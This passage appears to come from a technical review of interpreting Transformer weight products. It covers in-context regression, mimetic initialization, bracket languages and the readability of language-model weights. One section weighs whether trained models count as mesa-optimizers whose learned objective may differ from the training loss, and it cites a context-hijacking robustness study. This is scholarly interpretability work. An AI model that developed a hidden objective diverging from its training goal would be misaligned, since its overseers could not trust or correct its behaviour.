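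The test is good evidence that the later layers act almost linearly on sequences like those in training. It is weaker evidence about their weights, because the distilled layer's weights are newly trained, so its success doesn't show that the original products would work with the softmax removed. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the distilled products closely resemble the originals, but the example they show is a two-layer, one-head model trained on constructed tokens. They also replaced one layer at a time, and small errors could add up if all the later layers were replaced at once.

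### What the probes recover

The remaining evidence comes from two kinds of probe, both linear decoders that the researchers train separately for every layer and context length. The *target probe* tries to recover the next observation, $s_{t+1}$. The *preconditioning probe* tries to recover

$$\big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\big)^{-1} s_t$$

which is the current observation after the transformation that would let a single gradient step reach the regularized least-squares solution. (The researchers approximate the inverse with six steps of an iterative method.)

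In the softmax models, both probes become more accurate with depth and context length. The same holds for hidden-state and nonlinear systems when the formula replaces the raw observation with several past observations or the correct nonlinear features.

The linear models trained on a single fixed transition matrix serve as a control. The preconditioning probe worked poorly on them and barely improved with depth, so its success on other models is not just a by-product of having many layers. But a successful probe shows only that a quantity is present in the activations. It does not show that a diagonal product put it there, and whether probes can identify an algorithm at all is a separate question.

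### Swapping in an identity matrix

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) is a small study that intervened on the weights of a three-layer model. The model was trained to continue sequences of 40-dimensional vectors that follow $a_n = c\,a_{n-1} + d$, with a new number $c$ and vector $d$ for each sequence. It has eight heads per layer with key size 64, a 128-dimensional residual stream, LayerNorm and MLPs. Its mean squared error is 0.0001.

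Seven of the eight heads in the first layer attend to the previous vector. Bhargav and Gu applied the sum of these heads' value-projection products to vectors from the residual stream and plotted each output coordinate against the matching input coordinate. The points lay close to a line through the origin with a slope between 2.1 and 2.5 ($R^2 = 0.83$). The fit was worse on random vectors ($R^2 = 0.60$). The heads thus seem to copy along the directions the model uses, even though their summed product doesn't look like an identity matrix in a heat map, which weights all directions equally.

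Bhargav and Gu suggest that the rest of the output goes into directions the embedding doesn't use, because on average 84% of its length lies outside the 40 dimensions the embedding spans. This is weak evidence, since a random vector in 128 dimensions would have about 83% of its length outside any given 40-dimensional subspace.

The patterns are directly visible in the third layer, where all eight heads have a key-query product that resembles a positive identity and a value-projection product that resembles a negative identity. Bhargav and Gu call them *negative similarity heads*, which find vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. In their account, the first layer's rough estimate is too large, and these heads correct it. The account also predicts that if $c$ is negative, the third layer's attention map looks like a checkerboard, because the sequence alternates and every other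 vector resembles the current one.

They then tested the key-query reading. A product with key size 64 can't equal a 128-dimensional identity, so they used a random matrix for one factor and its pseudoinverse for the other. Their product leaves 64 random directions unchanged and maps the remaining 64 to zero. They made this replacement in the five of eight heads whose products most resembled an identity, and the error stayed at 0.0001.

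The result supports the reading, but the test was an easy one to pass:

- **Rounding.** With one significant figure, an unchanged 0.0001 could hide a change from 0.00006 to 0.00014.
- **No baseline.** Bhargav and Gu don't report what happens if the same five products become zero, which would make the heads attend to all tokens equally. If the error stayed the same, the identity pattern would be unnecessary.
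- **Intact heads.** Three heads in the layer kept their trained weights and may have been enough.
- **Simple sequences.** All the vectors in one sequence lie on a single straight line, since each step multiplies the distance from a fixed point by $c$ (or adds $d$ if $c = 1$). The heads therefore mostly compare vectors within one plane, apart from what positions and earlier layers add. A random projection onto half the directions preserves such comparisons well, typically changing squared lengths by only about 12% beyond an overall factor of one half.

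### Diagonal products in vision models

A positive key-query diagonal and a negative value-projection diagonal also occur together in vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) examined vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The key-query diagonal is clearly positive in many heads, the value-projection diagonal tends to be negative, and both fade in deeper layers. The value-projection product here is the sum over all heads. In language models, they found a similar but less clear pattern, often with the signs reversed.

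They used the pattern to choose starting weights for new models. Their scheme sets the key-query product to roughly $0.7I$ and the value-projection product to roughly $-0.4I$, adds random noise of comparable strength to each, and then splits each product into separate matrices. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this raised the accuracy of one small vision Transformer from 86.1% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, the gain was 3 to 4 percentage points with a simple training recipe, but only about half a point with a longer, more elaborate one.

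Further experiments on CIFAR-10 show which parts of the scheme matter:

| Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full scheme | 91.4% |
| Attention weights and position vectors copied from a pretrained model | 91.2% |
| Value-projection diagonal positive instead of negative | 89.7% |
| Key-query product only | 89.2% |
| Random instead of sinusoidal position vectors | 88.7% |
| Sinusoidal position vectors only | 87.4% |
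| Value-projection product only | 87.2% |

The simple formula thus works as well as copying the pretrained attention weights, which suggests that the diagonals capture much of what makes those weights a good starting point. Training can then change the weights, so this result doesn't show that the diagonals suffice in a finished model.

The importance of the position vectors suggests that this model computes something different from the regression models. When the model adds a position vector to each patch, an identity-like key-query product compares positions as well as contents. Trockman and Kolter calculate that, for random contents, a patch's expected scores are highest for itself and for patches with similar position vectors, which are mostly its neighbours. With a negative value-projection product, the head then subtracts a local average from each patch, which is a standard way to sharpen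 an image. This computation does not involve regression, although the heat maps look much like those of the affine-recurrence model.

Later papers extended the approach beyond attention. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) applies it to MLPs, and *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) applies it to models that replace attention with a running summary of the sequence. In Mamba, one such model, the matrices $W_C$ and $W_B$ play roughly the roles of query and key. Initializing $W_C^\top W_B$ near the identity barely changed recall in the first version of Mamba but improved it in the second, probably because the second version has several heads and no longer has extra linear layers after its convolution.

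## From readable weights to a claim about the algorithm

A few block coefficients can reproduce a trained model's loss, but concluding that the model runs gradient descent requires further evidence. Calling it a mesa-optimizer requires even more evidence.

### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

The term *mesa-optimizer* comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a set of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training a network is optimization in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective, the *mesa-objective*, may differ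 from the training loss.

The definition of an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. A Transformer's low prediction error therefore can't show that it is an optimizer, but its weights could.

The best case is the single linear layer. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the first channel of each token holds an initial prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$, where $\Phi_0$ is the starting matrix. The value-projection product has two blocks, $\eta I$ and $-\eta\Phi_0$, and the head adds

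$$\eta \sum_{t' \le t} \big(s_{t'} - \Phi_0 s_{t'-1}\big)\,\big(s_{t'-1}^\top s_t\big)$$

to the initial prediction. The first bracket is the error that $\Phi_0$ made on a past step. One gradient step on the total squared error over the sequence so far changes the prediction by exactly this amount. The trained layer matches the formula closely, but this satisfies only part of the definition:

| Part of the definition | What the weights of the single layer show |
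|---|---|
| Training produced the procedure | Yes, since the architecture doesn't force these blocks |
| The procedure improves a candidate | Yes, once, from a learned starting point |
| It searches among candidates | Only if a single gradient step counts as a search |
| It represents its objective explicitly | No, the layer contains a formula for the gradient but never computes the loss |

The objective isn't even unique. With a single number as the label and a starting matrix of zero, the layer predicts with the weight vector $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. That is one gradient step on the squared error. If the labels are all 1 or −1, it is also one step on the logistic loss (a standard loss for classification) with twice the learning rate. And it is the exact maximizer of

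$$\sum_i y_i\,w^\top x_i - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w\|^2,$$

which rewards agreement between predictions and labels and penalizes large weights. All three descriptions fit the same blocks, so inspecting the weights can't decide between them. A nonzero $\Phi_0$ helps, because the past errors then appear in the formula.

One could also require that the objective be a separate part that can be replaced without changing the search. The single layer fails this test, because making it minimize the absolute error would mean replacing the whole formula. But a hand-written program that hard-codes the gradient of one loss would also fail, and most people would still call it an optimizer.

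Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" more loosely, to emphasize that the model acquired the mechanism through training. They present their models as a "concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues described, and add that the phenomenon still needs study outside their controlled setting. The objective they propose measures only how well a linear rule fits the current sequence, so their account, even if correct, isn't evidence that Transformers pursue goals in the world.

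### The case for the deeper models

Von Oswald and colleagues concede that the compressed six-layer expression is hard to interpret as mesa-optimization, so they use predictions and probes to argue for mesa-optimization in the deeper models.

They first compare error curves and find that, at each context length, $k$ steps of their multi-layer preconditioning algorithm give almost the same error as a trained model with $k$ attention layers. This holds for the six-layer linear model and for softmax models with three and seven layers.

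The algorithm has adjustable coefficients, such as a step size for each layer. Von Oswald and colleagues chose them to make the algorithm predict as well as possible, not to match the Transformer. This matters because a flexible enough algorithm fitted to the Transformer's outputs could match them whatever the Transformer was doing. But the same loss determined both the algorithm's coefficients and the Transformer's weights, and any two methods that predict nearly as well as possible will make similar predictions. The three-layer comparison is therefore more informative than the seven-layer one, since shallow models have more room to differ.

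They also designed a *mesa-layer*, an attention layer that solves the regularized least-squares problem exactly. A two-layer model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer had the lowest error, and standard Transformers approached that error as they got deeper. This fits the hypothesis, but any method that converges to the least-squares solution would approach the same error.

Stronger evidence comes from a mistake that the models share with least squares. After training only on dynamical systems, the softmax models received linear regression problems as sequences of alternating inputs and labels. As they saw more examples, their error rose briefly and then fell. The paper attributes the rise to the first layer, which joins every token to the one before it. From $n$ examples, the model then gets $n$ correct pairs, each linking an input to its label, and $n-1$ spurious pairs, each linking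 a label to the next, unrelated input. Ordinary least squares on consecutive tokens makes the same mistake and has a similar error curve. This is good evidence that the models fit a linear map from each token to the next, but it doesn't show how they compute the fit.

### Gradient descent or a faster method

In their 2023 regression work, von Oswald and colleagues found that multi-layer linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They could match the models with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step and has one extra tuned parameter. It is reasonable to worry that with enough variants to choose from, some version of gradient descent will always fit.

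Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, propose a different kind of algorithm. Their comparison is *iterative Newton*, which builds up an approximate inverse of the matrix $S = X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the context inputs:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

Along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, while each Newton step squares the fraction of the error that remains. If $\eta\lambda = 0.2$, six gradient steps leave 26% of the error, while six Newton steps starting from $M_0 = \eta I$ leave less than a millionth of it.

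Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax Transformer on regression problems with 20 input coordinates and up to 40 examples. They froze it and trained a separate readout for each layer, which gave them a series of predictions to compare with successive steps of Newton's method and gradient descent. From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer made roughly as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

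They also trained models on inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, choosing the directions at random for each sequence. The Transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton steps, the same number as with equal variances, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Because the directions change with every sequence, no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could correct for the unequal variances, so the model has to compute the correction from the context.

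Fu and colleagues don't claim that the model runs Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also progresses in step with the layers. Fu and colleagues prove that a Transformer with $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton steps, but the proof uses ReLU attention without a causal mask, unlike the models they trained.

The two accounts are more similar than they appear. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the Newton-like behaviour of Transformers, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. The error formulas above also show that $k$ Newton steps starting from $\eta I$ give exactly the same predictions as $2^k$ gradient steps starting from zero. Final outputs therefore cannot distinguish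 six Newton steps from 64 steps of gradient descent. Only the intermediate layers can distinguish them, because a six-layer model that performs one gradient step per layer completes only six steps.

Another test for the six-layer linear models would be to measure the degree of the polynomial they compute. The multi-layer algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues derived on paper uses the original observations at every layer, so each layer raises the degree by two and six layers reach degree 13. A method that also transforms the context can reach degree 729. To check whether powers above 13 matter, one could take sequences whose activations stay within the clipping limits, multiply each whole sequence by a range of constants, and fit a polynomial to the output.

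### Three procedures that agree in training

Suppose that every training context contains the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with labels from a new linear rule each time, and that the query is always one of these two inputs. Then the following procedures all make perfect predictions:

- copy the label of the example whose input has the largest dot product with the query;
- take one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1;
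- solve the least-squares problem exactly.

The table shows what happens on other inputs when the rule is $y = 3x_1 + x_2$.

| Context | Query | Correct | Copying | Gradient step | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)\to 3$, $(0,1)\to 1$ | $(1,0)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $(1,0)\to 3$, $(0,1)\to 1$ | $(2,1)$ | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| $(2,0)\to 6$, $(0,1)\to 1$ | $(2,1)$ | 7 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

Testing a new query reveals copying, but distinguishing a gradient step from least squares requires a context of a different shape. This is less of a problem in the published regression tasks, because their random inputs already distinguish one gradient step from an exact solution. In deep models, the methods are again hard to tell apart because several converge to the same answer.

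One can also intervene on a single quantity. Suppose one doubles the first example's input in the second row to $(2,0)$ but leaves its label at 3. That example's contribution to the prediction doubles from 6 to 12 in the gradient step and halves to 3 in least squares, while copying still returns 3 as the whole prediction. In a model with separate channels, one could make the same change in the residual stream just before a particular layer to test the reading of that layer. One could also replace the preconditioned input that a probe finds with the one from another sequence and check whether the prediction changes as the theory requires.

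Some tests on unfamiliar data count against the algorithmic accounts. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Hill and colleagues found that Transformers trained on in-context least squares fail when the distribution of prompts changes, and that the models' behaviour correlates with the spectrum of the training data. The 2026 paper takes this as evidence that the models memorize rather than solve least squares. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent, because a gradient step with a fixed learning rate also fails on unfamiliar inputs, as the last row of the table shows. Distinguishing memorization from gradient descent requires checking whether the model fails in the same way as the proposed algorithm.

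Models can also be compared on adversarial inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), which supports a gradient-descent account, cites 2024 work in which attacks on one Transformer transferred poorly to Transformers trained from other seeds and to classical algorithms. Models with similar outputs on ordinary data therefore give different outputs on adversarial inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, takes the middle position that in-context learning is algorithmic but the training distribution shapes the algorithm. This fits the results on weight products, where both the coefficients and the preconditioners depend on the training data.

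### When inspecting one head misleads

A correct description of one head can give the wrong idea of how a model works. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for *Dyck languages*, which consist of balanced bracket strings like those Friedman and colleagues used. The textbook method for choosing a closing bracket keeps a stack of open ones, so a reader would expect attention to point at the most recent unmatched bracket, as it did in Friedman and colleagues' models.

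Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer models whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy a *balance condition* on the second layer's key-query product. Under this condition, an opening bracket's score may differ from its closing partner's, but the difference must be the same whichever closing bracket is the current token.

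The proof inserts many matched pairs into a string. These pairs don't affect which bracket should come next. If their contributions to the attention output didn't cancel, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer determine which bracket is still open. The balance condition makes this cancellation possible for every current token.

But many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one with a key-query product of zero. Such a head attends equally to every token. The values of matched brackets can still cancel, leaving a sum over the unclosed brackets, and a sufficiently large MLP can extract the type of the last one from that sum. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length. When they fixed the attention scores at zero and trained the rest, accuracy exceeded 99%. Someone reading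 only the key-query product would see that this head favors no token and might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in matching brackets.

A second theorem concerns single weight matrices. Any Transformer of a given size can be closely approximated by deleting entries from the weight matrices of a sufficiently large random one. With high probability, one can therefore prune the same large network in two ways, so that the results share one chosen weight matrix exactly but approximate quite different models. One then can't tell from that matrix alone which function the whole model computes. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and ordinary training may never produce them.

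The experiments suggest that training produces varied solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, and every model reached at least 97% accuracy. Across 40 random initializations, the average squared difference between attention patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. With one particular hand-specified first layer, the difference fell to 0.24. Constructed tokens may likewise make the linear regression models easier to read by leaving training fewer ways to arrange the computation.

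The models also reached high accuracy without learning a complete algorithm. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. An extra training penalty that encouraged balance improved their accuracy on long strings. The balance condition thus predicted an effect on accuracy that the attention maps didn't show.

Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict work that reconstructs whole circuits. Claims about the rebuilt linear models are better supported than claims based on a heat map of one head in a softmax model with MLPs, because the rebuild replaces every product at once and tests the complete model.

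### From toy tasks to pretrained models

A proof that a Transformer *can* run an algorithm does not show that training finds it. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that multi-layer Transformers can perform several steps of preconditioned gradient descent from any starting point. It then studies the best settings for that procedure instead of a trained model's weights. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the conclusions apply to trained models only if training arrives at the same procedure. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether findings from simplified models carry over to standard Transformers trained end to end.

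Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raise the same problem for language models. Researchers train most of the regression models on exactly the kind of task they later test, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. The dynamical-systems work partly addresses this because its models train only on next-token prediction, but every training sequence still comes from one narrow family of systems.

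Some of their other arguments are weaker. They point out that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, whose real weights are far less sparse. But rotating the residual stream would remove that sparsity without changing what the model computes, so dense weights don't rule out the construction. They also note that the language model GPT-J keeps its in-context ability during training while its key, query and value matrices continue to change, but those matrices can change a great deal while their products stay the same.

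Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Order also doesn't affect the output of a linear attention head that reads regression tokens without positional encodings. But LLaMA-7B's predictions change when the same eight examples are reordered, which rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

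Their experiments compare in-context learning with fine-tuning all or some of the language model's own weights. The gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' account updates a small linear model that exists only in the activations, so a mismatch with fine-tuning doesn't refute it. To test that account in a language model, one would first have to specify the implicit model's inputs, labels and loss when the examples are questions about capital cities. In the synthetic tasks, the researchers already know all three.

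## Reading weight products in language models

In a language model, tokens are pieces of text and the embedding is learned, so there are no known channels for dividing a product into blocks. A language model also seems to represent many more *features* (properties of the text, such as "inside brackets") than its residual stream has dimensions. Features then share dimensions, which is called *superposition*, and no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own channel. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

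Weight products are also harder to read in deeper models. A head in the second layer receives each word's embedding plus whatever the first layer added to it. If the first layer has 12 heads and no MLP, each side of the score is a sum of 13 vectors, so the score has $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms. Only one of these compares the original embeddings directly. The others also involve the value-projection products of first-layer heads, and they depend on where those heads attended. With 12 such layers, there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes from the embeddings to the output. MLPs add to the difficulty because they are nonlinear, so one can't multiply the weight matrices through them.

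Weights alone do show which heads could pass information to each other. Ferrando and colleagues describe a measure from the 2021 work that uses the value-projection products $B_1$ and $B_2$ of an earlier and a later head:

$$\frac{\|B_2 B_1\|_F}{\|B_2\|_F\,\|B_1\|_F}$$

The composition score of two heads ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. For random products in a 768-dimensional residual stream, it would be about 0.036. A high score shows that the later head reads directions the earlier one writes to, but not what those directions represent.

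### Words as rows and columns

The vocabulary is the only basis with a known meaning. If $W_E$ turns words into vectors and $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for each possible next word (a *logit*), then entry $(i, j)$ of $W_U P W_V W_E$ is the amount by which attending to word $j$ raises the logit of word $i$.

Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of this matrix to find heads that copy words, which avoided searching through its billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of words raises the logits of that same combination. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas random matrices have about as many positive as negative ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer attention-only model copy, which agreed with their inspection of individual entries. The test also takes little compute, because the matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues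 as $W_V W_E W_U P$, which is only 64 × 64 for a head of size 64.

The test can be wrong about individual words. The matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first word lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not as proof. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense, which doesn't fit a word-by-word definition of copying.

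Some entries in the vocabulary basis are side effects of others. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". This happens because the key-query product relates "keep" to the current word and the value-projection product relates "keep" to the predicted word, but neither depends on all three words. Someone reading the matrices would see the mistaken connections alongside the useful ones.

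The vocabulary basis works best for the first layer's input and the last layer's output. In between, heads read and write features that may not correspond to words.

### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition derives directions from the product itself, writing it as $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_k$. In a value-projection product, the head reads the attended token along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. In a key-query product, each term compares the attended token along $u_k$ with the current token along $v_k$. For a head of size 64, each product has at most 64 such pairs.

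*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Beren and Black that the singular vectors of Transformer weights often correspond to recognizable features. *Beyond Components*, a 2025 conference paper, splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and reports several independent computations within a single head. One of its test tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If one head performs several computations, a single description of it will leave some of them out.

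Singular vectors are least informative for the products that were easiest to read in the toy models. All singular values of an identity block are equal, so any set of perpendicular directions is a valid decomposition, and the software returns an arbitrary one. Nearly equal singular values cause a milder version of this problem. Features in superposition overlap, so perpendicular singular vectors can't match them all.

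Keeping only the largest singular values may discard learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter*, another 2025 conference paper, compares the weights of pretrained Transformers with random matrices and finds learned structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. It analyses single weight matrices, so the products may behave differently. A 2026 conference paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, decomposes MLP weights rather than attention weights.

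### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions serve as candidate features. If $d_p$ is the direction of feature $p$ and $f_p(t)$ its strength in token $t$, the attention score becomes

$$e_{t'}^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, e_t \;\approx\; \sum_{p,q} f_p(t')\, f_q(t)\;\, d_p^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, d_q$$

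The last factor is a fixed number for each pair of features and plays the same role as a block coefficient does for channels. The key-query product is therefore a *bilinear form* on features. The value-projection product is a *linear map*, because a feature of strength $f_q$ in the attended token contributes $f_q\,P W_V d_q$ to the current one.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to GPT-2 Small. In one example, the model has to predict the second "M" in a text where "WebM" appears twice, split into the tokens "Web" and "M". A head in layer 5 attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest contributions to this attention score come from pairing a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "the previous token was Web" feature at the first "M". The head then copies information about the "M".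 One "M" feature accounts for 35% of the activation of the feature that promotes the answer, and seven related features account for another 33%.

The hand-written head for dynamical systems makes the same comparison. A head in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small supplies the information about the previous token, much like the first layer of the softmax models trained on dynamical systems.

The sum over features is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. Ge and colleagues remove the reconstruction errors from their circuits because they can't interpret them, although the errors tend to contain information that helps the model.

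### Interference weights

Suppose that a two-dimensional residual stream represents three features as unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, and that a head's value-projection product is the identity. The head simply copies. Written in terms of the three features, however, the same product is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

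The negative entries reflect only the angles between the three features, so they don't show that each feature suppresses the other two. They may have almost no effect if the features rarely matter in the same context.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) uses the term *interference weights* for connections like these, which link interpretable parts of a model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. The study looks for them in a one-layer Transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, four softmax heads of size 64, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization or biases, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices, apart from the softmax and the MLP.

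To make the MLP readable, the researchers trained a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input, using 4,096 sparse features. They then multiplied out the weights for every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million *virtual weights*, over 100 times the number of original parameters. About 105 million of them come from the key-query products and 168 million from the value-projection products.

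The researchers scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* estimates how much removing it would change the output probabilities, in either direction. They computed it for every weight on about 537 million tokens of text. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute, so for the model as a whole they estimated it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

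One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" follows the token "IN". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, but other paths counteract it so reliably that it does little harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

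The size of a weight sometimes indicates whether it is helpful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the right characters, and those weights are helpful. But a feature that responds to the ends of French words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

Another feature shows how reading one path alone can mislead. It is active on line breaks within blocks of declarations in computer code, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from token positions. Attention supplies positional input that nearly cancels these, leaving a roughly constant amount. The feature depends on attention to detect that the surrounding text is code, while the direct path inhibits it on spaces and other whitespace, so that mainly line breaks activate it.

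Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss on new text by about 0.01, and removing 85% raises it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At intermediate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights are mixed, so effectiveness can't separate them.

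Even a perfect filter would leave many weights to read. Nearly half of the sampled weights are helpful on average, and preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights. That is roughly 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that solving this problem requires a better basis rather than a better score. They also point out that removing a single virtual weight has no equivalent among the original parameters, because changing an entry of $W_V$ or $P$ changes many virtual weights at once. The filtered model should therefore be read as a description of the Transformer rather than an edited version of it.

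### Training models to have readable weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the experiments use eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and the models were trained only on Python code.

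The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when the rest of the model is fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine weights. The first MLP produces one channel that is positive on any opening quote and another whose sign gives the type of quote. A head in a later layer uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type. The circuit's components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think one might be able to find the circuit from the weights without a task to guide the search.

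They doubt this for a more complex circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested. One of its heads has almost no query, so it attends about equally to all tokens and averages an "open bracket" signal across them. Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention can be enough for matching brackets, and this trained model uses it. The reading predicts an error on long lists, because they dilute the average. The full model makes this error, as do ordinary models of similar ability.

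Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. According to Turner and colleagues, a replication by Drori found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

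In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a describable role. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply had to recover at most 25%.

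| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still fail the test. The drop for Pythia-70m shows that it is easy to find a convincing description that fails on new text. The test covers only MLP weights, so it doesn't show how readable the attention weights are.

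In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) makes a much smaller change. Each value passes through a sigmoid, which limits it to between 0 and 1, and additional training penalties push it towards 0 or 1. The models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Depending on the design, 44–62% of the value channels vary with context and are close to 0 or 1 on most tokens. Oskin labels each of these channels with the words that activate it most, such as "businesses" and "taxes" for one channel, but only about half have a clear theme.

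Oskin reports that performance is on a par with an ordinary model, which somewhat overstates the results. When all heads use the simple sigmoid design, the model correctly predicts the last word of a passage 23.1% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary model. Perplexity, a measure of error, rises from 109 to 146 on the same test. Some other designs did better than the ordinary model. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

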